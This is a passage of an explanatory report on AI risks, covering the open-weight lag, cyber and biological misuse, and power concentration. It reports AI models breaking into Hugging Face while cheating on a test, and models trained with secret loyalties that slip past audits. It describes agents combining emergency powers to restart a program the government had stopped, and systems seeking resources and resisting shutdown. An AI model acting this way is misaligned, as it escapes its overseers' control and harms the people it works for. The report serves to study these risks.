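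That second point is much more contested. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleges that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by the research centre CSET). The analyst Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation from closed American models contributed little, if anything, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several.

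The best evidence that distillation has an effect comes from American companies' efforts to make it harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If losing access to American models' answers delayed GLM-5.5, Z.ai must have been getting something useful from them. But this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Compute also seems to matter a great deal. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

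### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most detailed measurement for a dangerous skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Some tasks suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while eight would normally require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

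Open-weight models did worse on long attacks. UK AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

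UK AISI uses the short tasks and the simulated attacks together to estimate a delay of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both always solved. An attacker could make more than forty attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and could usually tell whether a break-in had worked.

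CAISI's assessment, also from July, matches the British one on hacking. It found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

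Estimates for general capability vary more. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. The same month, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. In *How far behind are open models*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) measured the time between a closed model first passing a set score on a benchmark and an open-weight model reaching the same score. Across 17 benchmarks, the delay was 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on public questions or tuned them to the style of the test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, the model scored 91.4 per cent, while Claude Mythos Preview,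 a much stronger closed model, scored 92.9 per cent. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent. Part of that contrast arises because strong models score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, which limits how far apart their scores can be.

Researchers also cannot measure a delay until an open-weight model has caught up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its 4-to-7-month figure does not predict how soon other models will match them.

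Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release with open weights, provided an early test in July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that Amodei estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, though not in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack called The Last Ones, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the leaders averaged 20. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended company without human help once someone had given it a foothold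 in the network.

The delay has no clear trend. UK AISI found that it had shortened for hacking, but on Epoch AI's general measure it lengthened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model at hacking, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. That is near the top of UK AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the delay had not necessarily grown since July.

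### Does the delay protect anyone?

UK AISI argues that the delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues made the same argument in the longer 2023 version of their paper. A company could use the latest model to find flaws in its software and fix them before weaker models can exploit them. The delay doesn't protect against those who have a model first, or against a misaligned model.

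Some defenders seem to be using the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had spiked after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but a survey of individuals would miss many attacks on companies, and open-weight models had little time to catch up with Fable before the September survey.

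Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser. The exploits cost about $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. A head start of several months does little to help defenders against such an attack if updates reach users too slowly.

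Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same systems could stop millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since a technology company with its own security engineers can respond quickly, while a hospital may depend on equipment that only the manufacturer can update.

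Defending against biological threats may be harder still. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Even if it did, someone would have to test and manufacture the cure, and that could take far longer than the delays measured so far before frontier capabilities become widely available.

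The delay could also change quickly. Better safeguards against distillation and tighter limits on compute may lengthen it, as Z.ai's and Moonshot's difficulties suggest. It also depends on which companies publish their weights. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases, and that Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed at first. If the leading open-weight developers followed them, attackers would wait longer for a model they could run without supervision, but a single company that kept publishing could determine how long that wait is.

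## What could malicious people do with powerful AI, and what have they done?

Spreading a capability to many people is dangerous if some of them want to do great harm and could not do it otherwise. Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and most who do lack the skill. People with the skill, such as virologists, rarely want to use it that way. AI could give the skill to those who want to kill but don't know how, so more people could carry out an attack even if nobody's intentions changed.

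The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but those attempts caused no known deaths. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The worry about AI is that a group like this could now get expert advice whenever an attempt went wrong.

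The expected harm from misuse in a year is the number of people who seriously attempt it, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a successful attempt does. If ten people try in a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths that year. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens when one factor rises fivefold, and when all three do.

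| What changes | People who try | Chance each succeeds | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| More people have the skill | 50 | 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| The same ten people get better help | 10 | 5% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Each success does more damage | 10 | 1% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| All of these | 50 | 5% | 50,000 | 125,000 |

These are averages over many years without a successful attack and a few terrible years. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 10 per cent with ten people trying and about 40 per cent with fifty.

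The second row probably exaggerates the effect of new attackers, because it gives them the same chance of success as the original ten. If each of the forty newcomers had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the expected toll would rise to 1,400, not 5,000. Help for people already close to succeeding may therefore matter more than help for beginners, although most studies of misuse have tested beginners.

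### Biology

The cheapest way to study what AI knows about biology is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions on practical problems in virology. Expert virologists with internet access got 22 per cent right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, got 44 per cent. But an exam doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or be able to put a correct one into practice.

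Other researchers have asked people to write plans with and without AI. In an OpenAI study published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same month, RAND, an American research institute, also found no significant difference between attack plans that small teams wrote with and without 2023 chatbots. Newer models helped more. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people who had only the internet, though the groups were small.

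A good plan can still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that does not cause disease. They had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

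Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

AI seemed to help more with the intermediate stages. Sixty-nine per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

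The work was difficult partly because the models' answers often contained wrong genetic sequences or unsuitable reagents, and partly because it required manual skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Nearly all of them failed even though they had a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion.

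The trial is only partly reassuring. Five near-beginners finished the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet, and an attacker could take longer or recruit someone with training. The models in the trial are also well over a year old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes about sequences and reagents, even if they can do little to help someone with poor manual skills.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains that tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models were too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer rule out such help from its current models, and it has put stronger restrictions on them as a precaution.

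The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. One researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which provided mostly clerical help. Another user had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

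Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. The scientists were already trained, and several had institutional support. If a group like that wanted a weapon, AI would raise its chance of success but not the number of people who try, as in the third row of the table.

### What Claude Mythos Preview can do

Hacking has no bottleneck like laboratory work. An attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, and can retry a failed attack within seconds. Researchers can also test an AI model's hacking ability by having it carry out an entire attack on a practice network.

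Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The model changed many people's estimate of the danger. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the whole simulated company network in The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

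That network had no staff watching for intruders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes skill at finding flaws from skill at exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because the testers had an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

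The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The 21 major software organisations that Epoch AI tracks disclosed 262 per cent more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on a similar budget. When Mythos Preview scanned curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably a lower rate of false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious, both of which save human time.

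A later break-in at a real company partly addresses the objection that practice networks are too easy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in late July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. The models were acting on their own, so this was not misuse, but a criminal who could direct such models would have the same ability.

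### Recorded attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed an operation that the company attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. According to SecureWorld's trade-press report *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers used the programming agent Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded with only a small number, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

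Ten months later, Anthropic reported that this approach had spread to every type of attacker it had investigated. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, used AI agents to test whether security products could detect its malware and to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

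Criminals used Claude to work faster and reach more victims. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, they went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often did not understand the systems they had entered, and they left the details to Claude.

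Some of the attackers had few resources of their own. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations included two undergraduates. One of its automated searches of network equipment found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media, and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran this campaign for a month with access keys stolen from paying users of AI services, whose accounts supplied the compute.

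People have also used Claude in conventional weapons programmes. A group in northern Yemen used it in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

Anthropic concludes that people no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks, but its cases only partly support this. The company chose them because they were notable, it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI, and some of the people involved were already experienced. The evidence that AI made the operations faster and larger is stronger, because the report includes times and numbers of victims.

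The record could also understate the problem. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, not what attackers do with open-weight models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the recorded misuse involved models weaker than Mythos and Fable. Most of the harm so far is theft, extortion and espionage, and none of the cases is a mass-casualty attack, the main concern in the argument about biology.

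### What the polls could miss

If AI had already made cybercrime much worse, we might expect ordinary people to notice. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that Epoch AI/Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 showed no detectable rise in cyber incidents among US adults. This is some evidence against a sudden surge in attacks on individuals.

A smaller rise could go undetected. If each poll had asked 2,000 people and 10 per cent had reported an incident in June, the September figure would have had to reach nearly 12 per cent to stand out from sampling error. The comparison also begins in June, when several of the operations Anthropic describes were already under way, so the baseline already includes any earlier increase.

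People can't report an attack they don't know about. The Russian-speaking spies copied WhatsApp conversations without alerting the owners, and airline passengers may never learn that someone has looked at their records. A rare attack with enormous consequences also wouldn't show up in a poll until it happened.

Other surveys look worse. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report being a victim of a scam* describes a ten-point rise in a year in the share of Americans who say they have been scammed. That figure covers all scams, with or without AI, so it can't show what caused the rise. Police statistics wouldn't resolve this either, because few victims go to the authorities. In AP-NORC's February 2026 survey, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 28 per cent said they had told local or state authorities and 15 per cent said they had told federal law enforcement.

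### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have been using AI on a large scale too. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks disclosed about 2,500 serious flaws in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Some of the increase reflects greater interest in looking for flaws, but once a company knows about a flaw it can fix it.

How much this helps depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defenders fix 50 of them, the attacker's chance is still 92 per cent. If they fix 90 it falls to 40 per cent, and if they fix 99 it falls to 5 per cent. In practice defenders may do better, because attackers who use similar models will tend to find flaws that the defenders have already fixed.

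AI's skill at writing exploits also helps both defenders and attackers. Defenders can use a working exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which is partly why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. The same skill lets attackers use a flaw sooner after learning of it. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Automatic rewriting of malicious software also makes detection less effective. Attackers used to spend days or weeks rebuilding their tools once a security company learned to recognise them, and agents can now do much of that work unattended.

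The best-known sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect defenders to cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because the harm usually depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, may not be able to tell whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud. They would rely mainly on email filters, browsers and other protections that work regardless of who wrote the message. They also expect AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity, since defenders can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do.

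Anthropic's cases support the point about context. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for military customers while evading European trade controls, and each request, for a price quotation or a list of suppliers, looked ordinary. In biology, Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot allow all beneficial research and block all harmful research, because it cannot reliably detect a user's intent. Its answer is to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, but Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of relying on restricted access.

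The expectation of slow adoption fits criminals less well, since an extortion gang can try a new agent on the day it appears. Largely automated hacking spread from a state-sponsored group to lone activists in less than a year. Sceptics can reply that even this has not led to disaster, including after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched the early version of Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. That is a fair point about the models released so far, but it applies less to stronger ones, and criminals have had only months to learn to use the current models.

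The sceptical case is weakest for biology. Banks and software companies can learn from thousands of failed or limited attacks, and they can usually repair the damage. A pandemic could kill a great many people before anyone had a vaccine, so lessons from the first successful attack might come too late. The laboratory evidence still suggests that few beginners could carry out such an attack with the AI of 2025, but no published trial of comparable size has tested the models of late 2026, or people with laboratory training.

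## Could the people who control the best systems be the danger?

The companies that pay for the largest training runs get dangerous capabilities first, while criminals usually have to wait until those capabilities become cheap. A government can often get these capabilities from the companies by contract or by law. The companies also have the hardware to use them on a scale nobody else can match.

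Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Economic power is spread far more widely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns even 1 per cent of world GDP.

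OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* shows that they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This modestly limits the power of both sides, because a cloud company could cut off a developer that behaved recklessly, and most cloud companies could not build the models themselves. Google and Meta don't face this limit, because they own chips and also develop frontier models. Business customers also depend on few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

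### Why a coup takes so many people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could turn such a position into control of a country. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the telephones working. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Soviet hardliners had tanks in Moscow in August 1991, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

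Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance of secrecy rises to about 90 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another. But a thousand copies of one model would not act as a thousand independent checks on the plot, because they have the same weights and whoever controls the training may determine whether all of them obey.

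The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers as well as clerks, which today's systems cannot do. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could exploit such AI, and the group would have to defeat different institutions in each.

### Systems loyal to a leader

A head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey nobody else. The minister who wanted to use Heron to black out opposition districts still had to give the order to officials, and one of them might have gone to a newspaper. If AI agents did the officials' jobs, the minister would not have to run that risk.

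Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a similar worry in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He imagines a data centre full of AI tax agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents.

To get this far, a leader would have to overcome soldiers and officials who have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, a legislature that controls spending, and the courts. Barak notes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, and that few laws were written with its abilities in mind. Hadshar, quoted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks which evolved over centuries at human speed will work against vast AI workforces. Hadshar also thinks power could concentrate without a coup, while elections continue but matter less and less.

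The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an early test of who sets the limits on how AI is used. Stead and Hobbs call it a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the Pentagon later asked to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

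After the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, on a different legal basis, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

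Anthropic's refusal was an awkward check on the government, because nobody elected Anthropic. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argues that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". That principle is reasonable as long as somebody else can stop the president from misusing the system. A company's refusal also achieves little if a rival accepts the same contract.

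### Hidden loyalties

Someone at an AI developer could train a model to serve one person while appearing normal to everyone else. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. If Heron's chief executive had done this, every grid company that bought the model would have installed a system in its control room that secretly served the executive.

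A plot of this kind would have to get past the developer's engineers and security staff, the buyer's acceptance tests and any outside auditor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf, but may soon acquire them. They also consider all the main defences underdeveloped.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models of three sizes that researchers had given secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question a model detected few of these loyalties, and did only somewhat better when they knew whom the model was meant to serve. Checking the training data worked much better. That is encouraging if the culprit is a rogue engineer, but a chief executive may control the data records and decide what the auditors see.

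### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people in a company or government could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them to gain power gradually. Davidson and colleagues worry most about systems with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. A company's board, its regulators, its rivals and the press could try to intervene only if they knew what the system could do, and the people with access would have good reason not to tell them.

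Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources who know about the companies' internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources also said that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. They gave safety as the reason, and nothing in Mills's report suggests that anyone at either company is planning to seize power. But whatever the motive, keeping those models internal would mean that only the companies had access to them.

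The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, which slows a company's own research, while the reward for reaching much stronger AI first keeps rising. And if research speeds up, a release delay of the same length will mean a larger difference in ability.

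### When a lawful order to stop fails

All these checks depend on a system stopping when a court or a minister orders it to. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) examine how this could fail once AI agents run the data centres. In their threat model, civilian authorities keep their legal powers and may even own the hardware, but they can no longer observe, allocate or shut down important computing work, and they have no independent way to regain control. This could happen without anyone intending it, because several sensible emergency rules conflict, or because a group of people has captured the same machinery.

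One worked example begins just after a government stopped a high-risk AI program. Five agents handle military planning, cloud scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and continuity of service. During a crisis, different offices gave them four emergency powers, each with a plausible justification.

No agent can undo the stop alone. But the scheduler can classify the program as critical and create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and the continuity agent can then start the copy. Or the planning agent can declare the program critical while the cyber-defence agent flags the official who ordered the stop as unauthorised. The flag voids the order, and the continuity agent restarts the program.

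Five agents can form 31 different groups, counting single agents. Ten of these groups can defeat the stop. Eight contain both the scheduler and the continuity agent, and the other two contain the planning, cyber-defence and continuity agents without the scheduler. The four emergency powers can be granted in 16 combinations, counting none at all. Seven of these are dangerous, although no single power is dangerous by itself. An inspector who reviewed each agent or each power separately, starting from normal conditions, would find nothing wrong.

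The government needs a stop order that the agents cannot alter or override and that also covers copies and successors. Otherwise, the continuity agent can restart the program again, even if the government notices and repeats the order. However, the same rule can delay or block legitimate programs when the system that verifies them fails.

Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system. They ran no experiment, and their agents follow fixed rules instead of learning or planning. The example shows that separate approvals can add up to a power nobody approved, but not how often this happens in practice or whether it could bring down a government.

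Sahoo and Shenk argue that a successful coup needs officials who comply and armed organisations that enforce the new authority. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the president still had channels to dispute the plotters' claim that they had already won. Sahoo and Shenk think it is probably more plausible that an existing government would use AI to weaken its opponents, which requires no coup.

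### Does restricting access create the monopoly?

The strongest objection to restricting access is that keeping Heron from the gang may also leave the minister without a rival. Barak describes this as a trade-off between control and distribution, since limiting AI to fewer holders guards against misuse but concentrates power. He wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks. His employer sells access to AI, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

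Better alignment would not remove the problem, because AI that reliably does what its operators want makes them more powerful, as a LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* argues. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a power grab, and Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind. Barak thinks relying on them would be a mistake, because a model in a classified setting has little information about the outside world and may not recognise an illegitimate order. He also doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak state secrets.

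Those who favour restriction can reply that a small group of holders can still be held accountable. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier. An election commission and a parliamentary committee with their own access to Heron could have checked whether the blackouts were equipment failures. Barak adds that an AI monitor could read classified files that no human inspector may see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. But each additional holder is another possible source of a leak, and having several overseers helps little if the same leader appoints them all.

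Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties and abuse by insiders if they can inspect more than the finished model and report to someone other than its owner. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 falls short of this because it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and provides no public authority to receive the reports.

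Patel proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it should trust them even less when the model is training the next one. This argument is persuasive for models that misbehave by themselves, but weaker for a well-behaved model that could help a determined user build a biological weapon, because the company's researchers are less likely than the public to include such a user. If companies regularly disclosed what their internal models can do and what they use them for, outsiders would get some of the warning that a public release provides, without that risk.

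Journalists, small companies and ordinary citizens could use somewhat weaker models, including open-weight ones, to check what governments and large companies are doing. Barak considers this essential to democratic oversight. Publishing the best model's weights would end any monopoly on the model, but compute would remain concentrated, and users with more of it could run more copies. Google, with 5 million H100-equivalents, could run about 5,000 times as many as a company with 1,000.

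### Which mistake can be corrected?

A government can relax restrictions on a model if they prove too tight, but nobody can recall published weights that turn out to help people make pathogens. This favours starting with restrictions on the most dangerous abilities. Even then, someone must be able to make the holder of a restricted model give up its advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts it will lead to one must explain why the means of correction would fail. One explanation, from Davidson and colleagues, is that the holder could replace the people on whom courts and legislatures rely to enforce their decisions.

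Those institutions still had power in 2026, when Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and won in one. A legislature can therefore still make shared oversight and outside inspection a condition of exclusive access. If it waits until the holder no longer depends on human soldiers, officials and engineers, it may be unable to enforce either.

Someone who seized power with AI might not keep it for long. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argues that the plotter would have to trust AI systems in order to take power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself.

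## How could an AI system itself take control?

In a coup that uses AI, the system does what some person wants. A system could also gain control of computers, money or institutions without anyone wanting it to, as Heron did when it locked the engineers out of the control room. The argument that this could happen on a large scale starts with training. Training rewards results, so a system may learn aims that its developers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more compute and other resources, more access and more time in operation. A system with the wrong aims would therefore have reason to acquire these things and to stop people from taking them away, and it would succeed if it were capable enough.

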